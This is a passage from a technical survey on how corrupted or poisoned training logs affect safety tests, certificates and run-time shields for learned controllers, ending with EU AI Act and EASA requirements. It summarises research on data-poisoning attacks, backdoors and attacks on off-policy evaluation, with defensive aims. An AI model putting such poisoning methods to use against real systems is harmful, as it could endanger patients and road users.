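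Their remedy is an algorithm called Panacea. The user chooses a value of α and an upper limit on *k*, and Panacea calculates the cap on the weights that achieves this α, then reduces every larger weight to the cap. This doesn't require identifying the false trajectories. For the ordinary test with 1,500 trajectories, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the cap is about 148 if *k* is 1 and about 3.1 if *k* is 50.

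The table gives the number of false trajectories at which the worse policy passed. Ozisik and Thomas tried up to 150 false trajectories and gave Panacea the correct number each time.

| Test | Grid | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no cap | 49 | 49 |
| Ordinary, α = 0.1 | never | never |
| Ordinary, α = 0.5 | 68 | 59 |
| Ordinary, α = 1 | 55 | 53 |
| Ordinary, α = 5 | 50 | 49 |
| Weighted, no cap | 1 | 1 |
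| Weighted, α = 0.01 | never | 65 |
| Weighted, α = 0.5 | never | 65 |
| Weighted, α = 1 | never | 1 |

Panacea protects the ordinary test well at α = 0.1, but it makes the test harder for a new policy to pass. With the cap at 3.1, the new policy's estimated performance must exceed the old one's by a margin of about 0.095, nearly a tenth of the whole scale.

The results for the weighted test are less impressive than they look. According to Panacea's formula, when α is 0.5 or less, the cap is below the smallest weight in the log. Every trajectory then gets the same weight, and the test averages the logged returns regardless of what the new policy would do. On a clean log, such a test would reject nearly every new policy, including good ones. It approves a bad policy only when enough false returns raise the average. By this reasoning, that takes about 62 false trajectories in the diabetes experiment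 and about 250 on the grid. The diabetes estimate is close to the reported 65, and the grid estimate would explain why the grid test never failed within the range tried.

The four reviewers whose reviews NeurIPS (2020) published when it accepted the paper thought the problem was important but had reservations about the scope. The analysis covers only one class of safe learning algorithms and ignores attacks on the data used to choose the candidate policy. One reviewer doubted that a worst-case attack shows how much harm realistic errors would do. Another noted that users in some fields may have no realistic upper limit on the number of corrupted records. This last objection is the most serious in practice, because Panacea's guarantee fails if the developer sets the limit too low, and setting it may require an audit.

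### Small changes to recorded states

An attacker may also slightly alter genuine records instead of inventing new ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests five evaluation methods against this kind of attack. Bellman residual minimisation fits a *Q* function to the log. Three methods use importance sampling: the weighted version described above, a per-decision version that weights each reward only by the actions before it, and a consistent per-decision version that also divides by the sum of the weights at each step. The fifth, weighted doubly robust, combines importance weights with a *Q* function.

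The attacker knows the log, the policy under test and the evaluation method in full. It finds the transitions that most influence the estimate and changes only their recorded states, by a limited distance. Altering 3 to 5 per cent of the states produced errors above 340 per cent in the estimated value of a policy for treating HIV, and errors of 100 per cent in Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must climb a hill.

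The next table gives their 95 per cent intervals for the average percentage error, after rounding.

| Method | Cancer | HIV | Grid | Cartpole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual | 1 | 343–441 | 95–98 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Weighted | 0.7 | 0–0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Per-decision | 9–11 | 1–2 | 97–98 | over 4 billion | 98–100 |
| Consistent per-decision | 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–0.2 | 0 | 0 | 47–99 |
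| Weighted doubly robust | 3–4 | 140–893 | 26–27 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper labels these results with a corrupted share of "1.0", which doesn't fit the 3 to 5 per cent in its text. A separate HIV run at 5 per cent gave similar errors, including 334 per cent for Bellman residual minimisation.)

In Lobo and colleagues' experiments, weighted and consistent per-decision importance sampling were the most robust methods, but both failed in Mountain Car. The weighted method did badly in Ozisik and Thomas's experiments because the attacker there could add invented trajectories, whereas Lobo and colleagues' attacker made small changes to genuine ones. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the effect of small changes to many trajectories but gives little protection against a single invented trajectory whose weight exceeds all the others combined. Lobo and colleagues also kept the estimated probability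 of each logged action at or above 0.01, which limits the ratio at any one step to 100.

On every dataset where some method failed badly, another stayed accurate. A developer who ran both weighted importance sampling and a method that relies on a *Q* function would have seen them disagree sharply on the HIV, grid and Mountain Car datasets. This check takes little effort, but an attacker who expected it could try to mislead both methods at once. Lobo and colleagues did not test such an attack.

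Poor coverage made some estimates easier to corrupt. When the policy that produced the HIV log took random actions 25 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, the doubly robust method's error rose from 118 to 1,489 per cent.

Random changes of the same size caused no significant error, so these results don't predict the effect of ordinary sensor noise. Anomaly detectors did not reliably distinguish the deliberately altered transitions from genuine ones. In the cancer data, one detector flagged every altered transition but also 26 per cent of the genuine ones. At 5 per cent corruption, only about one in six of its flags would be correct. A second detector found 2 per cent of the altered transitions.

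Missing records can make an evaluation misleading even if every value in the log is accurate. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that when trajectories break off early, estimates stay unbiased if the reason for the gap carries no further information about the outcome, but can be biased if it does. For example, estimates could be biased if a log loses patients when they deteriorate and move to another ward. Developers can correct this bias by giving more weight to similar patients who stayed, provided they can model why the others left.

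### Contaminated calibration data

Some safety tests check a model's predictions rather than a whole policy. Conformal prediction turns a prediction into an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts a patient's glucose an hour ahead. The developer takes 999 records that the model was not trained on, sorts the model's errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 900th is 25 mg/dL. If future patients resemble the calibration records, their glucose will be within 25 mg/dL of the prediction at least 90 per cent of the time. A controller could then withhold insulin whenever the lower end of the interval is below 70 mg/dL.

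A few wrong calibration records usually do limited harm here because the method, like the median, uses only the rank of each error. Under Huber's model, if a fraction ε of the calibration records comes from an arbitrary source and the target miss rate is 10 per cent, the actual miss rate is at most 10/(1 − ε) per cent. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the target by 1 − ε, which at 1 per cent corruption means aiming for 9.9 per cent.

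The width of the interval is more vulnerable. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, prove how far false records can move the threshold. At 5 per cent corruption, the threshold can rise from the 90th percentile of the clean errors to about the 95th. Once the corrupted fraction ε reaches the target miss rate, the width has no upper bound, and the controller above might never give insulin. As with a shifted median, more data doesn't help if the same share is wrong.

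In Huber's model, the false records dilute all the genuine ones evenly. A fault that hides the hardest cases does more damage. For example, if a glucose sensor's reading freezes while glucose is falling rapidly, an algorithm that predicts little change will seem accurate when its errors are largest. The table compares the worst miss rates for a 10 per cent target, ignoring sampling error.

| Corrupted share | Even dilution | Hardest cases hidden | Highest threshold under even dilution |
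|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 90th percentile |
| 1% | 10.1% | 11% | 90.9th |
| 5% | 10.5% | 15% | 94.7th |
| 9% | 11.0% | 19% | 98.9th |
| 10% | 11.1% | 20% | no limit |

The difference is proportionally greater for a strict target. If the developer aims to miss only 0.1 per cent of cases and the log omits the hardest 1 per cent, the true miss rate is 1.1 per cent, eleven times the target.

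Filtering out suspicious calibration records can help or make things worse. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) shows that the benefit depends on how much more often the filter keeps clean records than corrupted ones. If 5 per cent of the records are corrupted, and the filter keeps 95 per cent of the clean records but only 20 per cent of the corrupted ones, the corrupted share falls to 1.1 per cent. If the filter keeps both kinds equally often, the share stays at 5 per cent.

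The filter must also leave the distribution of clean prediction errors largely unchanged. If it discards the 5 per cent of clean records with the largest errors, the 90th percentile of the remaining records is only the 85.5th percentile of the original clean data, and the miss rate rises to 14.5 per cent. An evenly diluted 5 per cent corruption could raise it to only 10.5 per cent without any trimming. Wang's numerical guarantees therefore require an independent sample of clean records to measure the filter's effect on these errors.

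Alarms for unusual readings have the opposite problem. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proves that, in realistic settings without an attacker, a reference set containing some outliers leads to fewer false alarms than the target allows, but it also makes real outliers harder to detect. Suppose a developer wants a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and compares each new reading with 999 supposedly normal ones, ten of which are faulty. A new faulty reading that looks less extreme than those ten ranks 11th out of 1,000 at best, outside the top 1 per cent, so it doesn't trigger the alarm. The paper's solution is to check and label a limited number of the most suspicious reference records.

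Clean calibration data can also give too little coverage by chance. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that the usual coverage guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With clean data from only 19 patients and a 90 per cent target, the intervals have about an 8 per cent chance of covering fewer than 80 per cent of future patients.

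### Guarantees from sampled scenarios

The scenario approach is a way to choose a design that satisfies a safety constraint in all *N* sampled situations, and to bound how often that design will violate the constraint in new ones. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a standard result of this kind. For a design with five adjustable parameters, about 3,800 samples are enough to ensure that the chance of a violation rate above 1 per cent is at most one in a million. The guarantee assumes the samples are independent and come from the distribution the system will face.

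If a fraction ε of the samples comes from another source, the limit on the violation rate rises from 1 per cent to 1/(1 − ε) per cent, for the same reason as in conformal prediction. If the log omits situations that make up 1 per cent of real operation, the limit rises to about 2 per cent, because the design could fail in all of them.

Because the design has to satisfy the constraint in every sample, one false extreme, such as an impossible braking distance, can make it far too cautious or leave no design that works. Both *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) describe versions of this method that let the developer discard outliers. Discarding samples weakens the guarantee, since the design may fail in similar situations. If those samples were real emergencies, the developer has removed the cases that the constraint was meant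 to cover.

### Testing on something other than the log

The best protection against a fault shared by training and testing is test data from different instruments, staff and software. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five models for predicting chronic kidney disease met a 90 per cent coverage target on test data from their original source, but coverage for all five was between 21 and 25 per cent on patients from a separate hospital dataset. The cause was a difference between the patient groups rather than corruption, but testing on the original source alone would have missed either problem.

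Testing on independent data does not repair a policy that learned from bad records, and the independent data can contain errors too. If the old policy also generated the independent log, the developer still needs importance weights or a fitted model to score the new policy.

With a simulator, the developer can run the new policy and count violations directly, without importance weights, and can test rare emergencies as often as necessary. But many developers fit simulators to logs. In the earlier controller example, a simulator with the corrupted growth factor would show the controller bringing the state to zero in one step, while the real state would grow without limit. The simulator's parameters therefore need a source other than the training log.

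*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to allow for differences between a simulator and the real system, by bounding the risk that a model makes mistakes when its inputs or outcomes shift within a region the user specifies. The bound covers disturbances after deployment, not false training records, so the developer has to choose a region large enough to include the simulator's errors.

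Trials on the real system don't depend on logs or simulators. Developers can start in shadow mode, where the new policy recommends actions but the existing controller or a person still decides. This exposes strange recommendations without risk, but it can't show how mistakes compound, because the new policy's actions never affect the next state. Seeing how they compound requires a supervised trial in which the policy acts and someone can take over.

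Like the simulated tests described earlier, such trials are usually too small to find rare failures and can miss a backdoor. To bound the effect of corrupted records in untested situations, a developer needs a guarantee about the training process.

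## Certificates that bound the effect of corrupted data

Many of the theoretical bounds described earlier exceed the largest possible loss at realistic corruption fractions. Certificates can give more useful numbers. A certificate proves that a policy's action would stay the same, or that its return would stay above a stated minimum, if up to a given number of training records were changed. The developer adapts the training method to the proof, then uses the trained policies to calculate the certified radius, which is the largest number of changed records the proof covers.

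### Separate training and a vote

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes what it calls the first such certificate for offline reinforcement learning. The method assigns each trajectory to one of, for example, 50 groups by a fixed rule that depends only on that trajectory. For video games, the rule adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of groups. An ordinary algorithm then trains a separate policy on each group. In use, the policies vote on the action in the current state, and the controller takes the action with the most votes.

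Adding or deleting one trajectory affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 38 policies vote to brake and 12 to coast. With twelve false trajectories, braking would still win by at least 26 to 24. A thirteenth could produce a tie. The radius is therefore about half the winning margin, and even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand only 24 changes.

Those 24 trajectories are 2.5 per cent of a log of 976 but only 0.024 per cent of a log of 100,000, because collecting more data doesn't raise the limit. Splitting the data into more groups raises it but leaves each policy with less to learn from. To withstand changes to 1 per cent of 100,000 trajectories, a developer would need just over 2,000 groups of about 50 trajectories each, and a unanimous vote among the policies.

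An altered trajectory counts as two changes, because the alteration removes the true version from one group and may add the false version to another. The 38 to 12 vote is therefore certified against only six altered trajectories, and a unanimous vote against only 12. Most accidental errors are alterations. A developer could avoid the double count by assigning trajectories to groups based on something the errors can't change, such as a serial number.

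Small groups are a particular problem in rare situations. If a hospital split the 5,228 patients behind GLUCOSE into 50 groups, each would have about 105 patients, only about eight with a reading below 70. If just 20 patients in the whole log had some rare complication, at least 30 of the 50 policies would have learned from none of them. If those 30 happened to guess the same action, they could outvote the rest, and the certificate would have a substantial radius for an action that almost no evidence supports.

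### Where the margins are narrow

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, Freeway (crossing a busy road) and Breakout (hitting a ball with a bat), and on a simulated driving task called Highway. With 50 groups and the simplest of their three learning algorithms, the average radius was 16.8 in Freeway, 7.2 in Highway and 2.1 in Breakout. The policies tend to agree in Freeway because the right action is usually to go forward, whereas the right action in Breakout depends on exactly where the ball is. Margins can also be narrow at critical moments, such as when the ball is about to reach the bat and a single wrong move loses it.

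To widen such margins, Wu and colleagues also tried adding up the votes from the last few steps. In their example, six policies split three to three in the current state, so changing one policy could alter the action. Over the last seven steps, the total is 36 to 6. Each changed policy can move at most seven votes, so changing two policies would not alter the action.

Adding up votes over several steps makes sense only if the right action rarely changes from one step to the next. In Highway, doing so over four steps cut the average score on a clean log from 29.1 to 13.4. A driving controller that needs several steps of new votes to override earlier ones may brake too late, even if it is well protected against corrupted data.

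Developers may care more about whether corrupted data can cause one dangerous action than about whether it can change the action. If 30 policies vote to brake, 15 to coast and 5 to accelerate, eight changed votes could make the car coast, but making it accelerate would take 13. Wu and colleagues use this kind of calculation to bound the return. They work out which actions a given number of changes could produce in each state, follow every resulting branch, and take the lowest return as the bound.

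The calculation requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of patients or roads. The number of branches also grows so fast that COPA stopped after 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. Liu and colleagues report that the highest score COPA could certify was about 5 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout, while the average scores they measured for COPA policies trained on clean logs were 16.4 and 325.7.

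### Training with noise

Liu and colleagues base their certificate on differential privacy, which requires a training method to hide whether any one person's record was in the data. To do this, the method must limit how much each record influences the trained model.

At each training step, the method draws a random batch of records and calculates how each one would change the network's parameters. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, averages the results and adds random noise. One record can then move the parameters only a little, and the noise makes that movement hard to distinguish from chance. The trajectory version instead limits the total change from each trajectory.

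The privacy loss λ measures how much influence remains. If two logs differ by the permitted number of records, the probability of any training outcome under one log is at most e^λ times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. If returns lie between 0 and *b*, and training on the clean log gives an average return of *J*, the average return after corruption is at least

e^(−λ)(*J* − *b*δ).

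The formula follows because an average return is a sum of the chances of exceeding each possible return, and corruption can shrink each chance by a factor of at most e^λ, after the allowance. With *J* = 80, *b* = 100 and δ = 0.001, the guaranteed average return is at least 72 when λ is 0.1 and at least 40, half of *J*, when λ is 0.69.

More changed records mean a larger λ. In the simplest case, λ is proportional to their number, so if changing one trajectory gives a λ of 0.01, changing 69 halves the guaranteed return.

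To certify single actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and take the action they choose most often. That action is certified as long as its smallest possible vote share after corruption exceeds the largest possible share of any other action. Their return guarantee, unlike COPA's, also covers continuous actions and systems with random outcomes.

The table gives the results for DQN, a standard form of Q-learning, on logs of two million transitions per game. The radii are averages over the states in test runs. COPA used 50 groups.

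| Game and method | Return on the clean log | Changed trajectories tolerated | Changed transitions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no protection | 20.1 | none certified | none certified |
| Freeway, noise 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 128.1 |
| Freeway, noise 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 145.5 |
| Freeway, noise 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 160.0 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | not applicable |
| Breakout, no protection | 385.4 | none certified | none certified |
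| Breakout, noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Breakout, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Breakout, noise 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | not applicable |

At a similar clean return, the new method tolerates almost six times as many changed trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but hardly more in Breakout. With either method, the return is about a sixth lower than without protection, even if the log contains no corrupted data. The loss can be much larger with C51, another learning algorithm, for which noise 2 reduced the Breakout return from 389.3 to 102.7.

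The size of the guarantee depends heavily on whether corruption is counted in trajectories or transitions. At noise 2, the average radius in Freeway is 6 per cent of the 976 trajectories but only 0.007 per cent of the transitions. A trajectory has about 2,050 transitions, so the trajectory certificate covers nearly 120,000 wrong transitions if they all fall in the same 58 trajectories. If each wrong transition is in a different trajectory, the trajectory certificate covers only 58, while the transition certificate covers about 145. The two certificates need different training methods, so a developer must decide before training which kind of error to expect.

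### Seven per cent, and of what

In the best-known result from this work, Liu and colleagues certify that returns fall by at most 50 per cent when up to 7.17 per cent of trajectories are corrupt in Freeway, and 2.05 per cent in Breakout. They give COPA's corresponding figures as 0.008 and 0.0075 per cent, which makes the new method look about 900 times better in Freeway.

But 0.008 per cent of 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The figure does fit the log that Wu and colleagues used, which had 121,892 trajectories, of which 0.008 per cent is about ten. Since 7.17 per cent of 976 is 70, the new method tolerates about seven times as many corrupted trajectories. In Breakout, the counts are about 75 out of 3,648 and 16 out of 209,049, a factor of about five. Most of the difference between the percentages comes from the size of the logs. (The counts aren't fully comparable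 either, since COPA's return bound covers only short runs and counts an alteration twice.)

The certified radius also depends on how the proof tracks privacy loss. The results above use Rényi differential privacy, a more refined accounting method than the simple formula. With the simple formula, the average trajectory radius for DQN in Freeway at noise 2 is 0.7 instead of 58.7. Both figures are correct lower bounds, so a small radius may mean that the proof is weak rather than that the policy is fragile.

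In one test, Liu and colleagues compared the guarantee with the actual damage. They trained policies at a noise level of 2 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and corrupted the rewards in some of the 2,000 trajectories. The return without corruption was 87.0.

| Corrupted trajectories | Guaranteed return | Return with random rewards | Return with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
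| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The policies performed much better than guaranteed, but these attacks changed only the rewards. The guarantee also covers false states and actions, and attacks designed for this training method, so the gap doesn't show how loose the guarantee is.

### From returns to accidents

A guarantee of half the return is weak evidence of safety, because a controller that drove perfectly on half its runs and crashed immediately on the rest might satisfy it.

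The same mathematics can bound the accident rate directly, although Liu and colleagues report results only for returns and actions. Their proof also implies that corruption can raise the average of any quantity between 0 and *b* to at most e^λ times its clean value, plus *b*δ. Suppose 0.1 per cent of runs end in a collision after training on the clean log. With *b* = 1, λ = 0.69 and δ = 0.001, corruption could raise that to at most 0.3 per cent. A third of this limit comes from δ, so a developer who wants a useful limit on rare accidents needs a δ much smaller than the accident rate.

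These averages are taken over the randomness of training. A developer who trains one policy and installs it in every car could get one with a collision rate above the average. If the average collision rate is at most 0.3 per cent, the chance that a particular policy has a rate of 3 per cent or more is at most one in ten. Testing the chosen policy in an accurate simulator would give a better estimate of its own rate.

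They would also have to measure the clean collision rate in situations like those the controller will face. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the test runs, the guarantee does not bound how often the controller crashes when the trigger is present. Voting still offers some protection in that case. Three poisoned demonstrations were enough to make Bühler and Schutera's robot arm freeze, but in a log split into 50 groups, with one policy trained on each, the same three could change at most three votes. However, splitting 320 clean demonstrations this way would leave only about six for each policy.

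### Following every possible update

Splitting the data and adding noise both make the policy worse. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) leaves the training method unchanged and calculates every result it could have produced.

Suppose training adjusts a single number, a braking force between 0 and 1. Each step moves it halfway towards the average force in 100 records, which is 0.6. If any one record may be false, the correct average could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.61. Starting from 0, the braking force lies between 0.295 and 0.305 after one step, between about 0.44 and 0.46 after two, and eventually between 0.59 and 0.61. If a force of 0.55 is enough to stop in time, the trained controller is safe whichever record is false.

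A neural network has too many parameters for an exact calculation. Sosnin and colleagues therefore enclose the possible updates in a simpler, slightly larger region and track that region through training. If every network in the final region takes the safe action, so does the network actually trained. The approach applies to any method that trains by gradients, and it covers backdoors as well as ordinary poisoning. But the excess can build up from step to step until the region contains unsafe networks that no corrupted log could have produced. This problem could be worse for Q-learning than for behaviour cloning, because each Q-learning target depends on uncertain earlier estimates.

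*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) combines certificates for poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning (removing a record's influence after training) in one framework. COPA and the method of Liu and colleagues still appear to be the main certification methods designed for offline reinforcement learning.

### If the log is already corrupt

Wu et al. and Liu et al. both define their guarantees for a clean log that someone might later corrupt. But a developer usually has a log that may already contain errors, and wants to know what a certificate computed from it proves.

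The argument for single actions also works from a corrupted log back to the clean one, because the number of trajectories by which they differ is the same in both directions. If at most 12 trajectories were added or deleted, a vote of 38 to 12 among policies trained on the corrupted log proves that the clean log would have produced the same action. If that action is wrong, the added or deleted trajectories didn't cause the mistake.

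Reversing the return guarantee is less useful, because the reversed guarantee bounds how well a policy trained on the clean log would have done, and the developer will use the policy trained on the corrupt one. With an accurate simulator, the developer could measure that policy's return directly. Without one, they would have to estimate *J* from the log, and a single false trajectory can badly distort the estimate. Panacea limits this distortion, but only for a known number of false trajectories. The return guarantee is most useful for corruption that occurs after the log has been checked, for example if a hospital audits its log in January and a contractor handles a copy before retraining in June.

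In every case, the developer needs an upper limit on the number of changes. The log alone can't provide this limit, as Zhang and colleagues proved for logs with poor coverage. Pandian and Baheri's repair method gives no certificate of this kind, but its verified runs provide some evidence from outside the suspect log.

Faults with a common cause are especially misleading. Suppose a faulty glucose meter affected 100 of 976 trajectories. If the trajectories are assigned to 50 groups effectively at random, about 43 groups will contain at least one affected trajectory. The 43 policies trained on those groups may all learn the same mistake and outvote the other seven. The certified radius would be 17, and nothing in the vote would show that the meter had affected 100 trajectories.

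A developer could reduce this problem by putting all the trajectories from one meter, vehicle or contributor in the same group. The proof only requires that each fault affect a limited number of groups. A unanimous vote among 50 groups would then withstand any errors from 24 sources, however many trajectories they supplied. But policies trained on data from different hospitals or vehicles may disagree more often, which narrows the voting margins. The method also fails if an attacker can supply data under many names.

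### Proofs about a model fitted to bad data

Network verification takes a trained network and proves that its output stays within set limits for every input in a chosen range. For example, it might prove that a dosing network recommends no insulin for any measured glucose below 70, whatever the other inputs. This proof holds no matter how many errors the training log contained, and it also rules out a backdoor that would give insulin in that range.

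Such proofs cover single decisions. Proving that a patient's glucose will not fall below 70 three hours after a dose requires a model of how the patient's body responds.

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) defines control engineers' two standard tools for proofs of this kind, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions. A barrier function gives every state a score, which is at least zero in the starting states and negative in the unsafe ones. The score may fall as the system moves, but the rate of fall must shrink to zero as the score approaches zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A Lyapunov function is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the system moves, which proves that the system approaches the goal. In both cases, the condition on how the function's value changes depends on the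 system's real dynamics.

In the hand-worked controller example from earlier, a stability proof holds for the fitted model but not for the real system. The real system multiplies its state by 1.2 at each step, but one false record led to an estimate of about −0.006 for that multiplier. With the squared state as the Lyapunov function, the controller brings it to zero in one step in the fitted model, which proves that the model is stable. In the real system, the squared state grows by about 45 per cent a step under the same controller. If the safe region extends to a state of 10, a disturbance of 1 drives the state out of it after 13 steps.

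Proving stability for a range of models is a sensible precaution, but the true model can lie outside that range. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval from that corrupted log runs from about −0.25 to 0.23, but the true value is 1.2. A plot of the prediction errors would expose this fault, but Russo found attacks that leave no sign in those errors. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes poisoning as a realistic way to bias a learned model, because the attacker needs access only to the data.

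Developers often train the barrier function itself as a neural network, alongside the controller. Training penalises violations of the barrier conditions in the sampled states but doesn't prove that the conditions hold everywhere. Yu and colleagues tested a learned controller for a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others in simulation. Nobody had deliberately corrupted its data, yet the drone was clear of unsafe states only 93.99 per cent of the time. The condition on how the barrier score changes held only 45.38 per cent of the time, so the learned function did not prove that the controller was safe.

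Yu and colleagues improved both networks by monitoring 1,000 runs, flagging the states where the drone was unsafe or a condition failed, and retraining on those states. The share of time spent outside unsafe states rose to 99.13 per cent. Flagging only the unsafe states raised it to 96.61 per cent, so the failed conditions gave useful early warning. The repaired drone was still unsafe for about one second in a two-minute run, and Yu and colleagues do not guarantee that the repair is correct.

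This kind of monitoring can also reveal that a model was fitted to a bad log, because the new data come from running the system. It can't if the monitor relies on the sensor that corrupted the log.

### Run-time shields

A run-time shield checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any unsafe action, usually with the nearest safe one. It can block an unsafe action whether the cause was a mistyped record, a backdoor or ordinary lack of data, and it doesn't require an estimate of the corruption fraction.

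A shield depends on a model of the system, though usually a much simpler one than the controller's. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting any of ten obstacles. Their shield kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance, *mv*²/(2*F*), where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed towards the obstacle and *F* the maximum braking force.

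Stolz and colleagues trained the controllers with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, then changed these values without updating the shield. Collisions occurred mainly when the true braking force was lower, or the true mass higher, than the shield's values. At a speed of 2, the shield's values give a braking distance of 1. If the true braking force is only 1, the vehicle needs a distance of 2 to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 70 per cent of its original speed. When the shield had the correct values, there were no collisions at any setting they tried.

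The cause here was a change in the vehicle, not corrupted data, but a shield whose braking force came from a bad log would fail in the same way. The shield's few parameters are easy to check, though. An engineer can weigh a vehicle and measure its braking distance on a test track in an afternoon, but cannot feasibly check a million logged transitions.

An engineer who is unsure of the braking force can also assume a low value, since underestimating it doesn't cause collisions, but the shield will then intervene more. Halving the assumed force doubles the distance the vehicle must keep, and in a crowded space the vehicle may never reach its goal.

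Frequent interventions could be a sign that corruption has damaged the controller, especially if they cluster in one kind of situation. They aren't proof, because some of the changes Stolz and colleagues made led to more interventions but equal or better performance. Developers should mark each intervention in the log regardless, for the same reason they should mark a safety driver's braking.

Shields suit some systems better than others. For a shield to work, every state it treats as safe must offer at least one action that keeps the system safe. A car can usually brake, but an insulin pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so a shield that waits until glucose is close to 70 mg/dL may act too late. The shield has to limit doses hours in advance, which requires a model of how insulin acts in that patient. Developers often fit such models to logs.

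A shield also needs correct readings while it runs. The faulty glucose meter in the earlier example, which gave wrong readings in both training and testing, could also make the shield allow a dose it should block. A shield for such a pump therefore needs a second glucose sensor of a different kind and a dose limit that doesn't depend on either sensor.

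## What standards require and how a certifier can count corruption

A certifier is the person or organisation that decides whether a controller is safe enough to use. Most of the guarantees described so far are of little use to a certifier without an upper limit on the number of wrong records in the training log. The log alone can't provide that limit. The European Union's AI law and its aviation guidance both call for developers to keep training data accurate and secure, but neither sets such a limit.

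### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's text with amendments up to July 2026, requires the data for training and testing these systems to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's summary above the text omits the qualifier and describes the data as "free of errors", a standard few real logs could meet. The summary isn't legally binding.

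Under the binding version, compliance depends more on the developer's effort than on the harm that the remaining errors could do. A hospital with 1 per cent of its recorded doses wrong might comply if it had done everything possible to correct them, while one with 0.01 per cent wrong might not if it had ignored errors that were easy to fix. The first hospital's controller could still be more dangerous.

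The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, security measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Systems that keep learning in use must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs, as in the earlier example of a robot that retrains on its own near misses. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare how many training records were wrong. It directs the Commission to encourage methods of measuring accuracy and robustness, so a figure for wrong records could still come from that work.

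These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. European standards bodies have also published a technical report on data quality, CEN/CLC TR 18115, which offers information rather than requirements. Its iTeh Standards page, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, lists certification bodies and auditors among the intended readers.

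### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes into more detail in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, 2024). It asks applicants to write down quality requirements for their data, including accuracy, and to check the data against them throughout preparation. Applicants should also be able to trace each data set to its source and reproduce every processing step. The paper lists sources of error to look for, including sensors, manual labelling and the removal of supposed outliers.

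The quality requirements start from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data. Someone who doubts a runway coordinate in a navigation database can survey the runway again, but nobody can go back and measure a patient's glucose on a night last year. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists DO-200B, the American edition of ED-76A, as insufficient for AI.

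Some of EASA's suggestions could let corruption into a log or leave it there. The paper says a missing value can be filled in, generally with the average for the data set. If a glucose meter tends to fail when glucose is very low, this would record emergencies as ordinary readings. The paper also recommends that test data for safety-related systems share no data points with the training data. A random split would meet that condition but leave the same faults in both sets.

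EASA's objective on the stability of the learning algorithm comes closest to addressing how much corruption matters. The applicant must analyse how training responds to changes such as replaced data points, added noise or labelling errors, and define how much instability is acceptable. A developer could therefore pass by testing small random errors and learn nothing about a fault that affects every record of one rare situation. EASA covers deliberate poisoning separately, in its provisions for organisations.

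Another objective is to provide a quantified limit on how much worse a model will perform in use than it did in development. EASA acknowledges that the theoretical limits for large neural networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. The limits also depend on the assumption that the training records come from the conditions in which the model will operate, and a corrupted log violates that assumption.

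For now, this guidance covers few of the controllers discussed here. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will at first accept only systems that learn offline from labelled examples. EASA also excludes machine learning from components at design assurance levels A and B, the two most critical of five. Behaviour cloning learns from labelled examples, since each logged action labels a state, but offline reinforcement learning doesn't.

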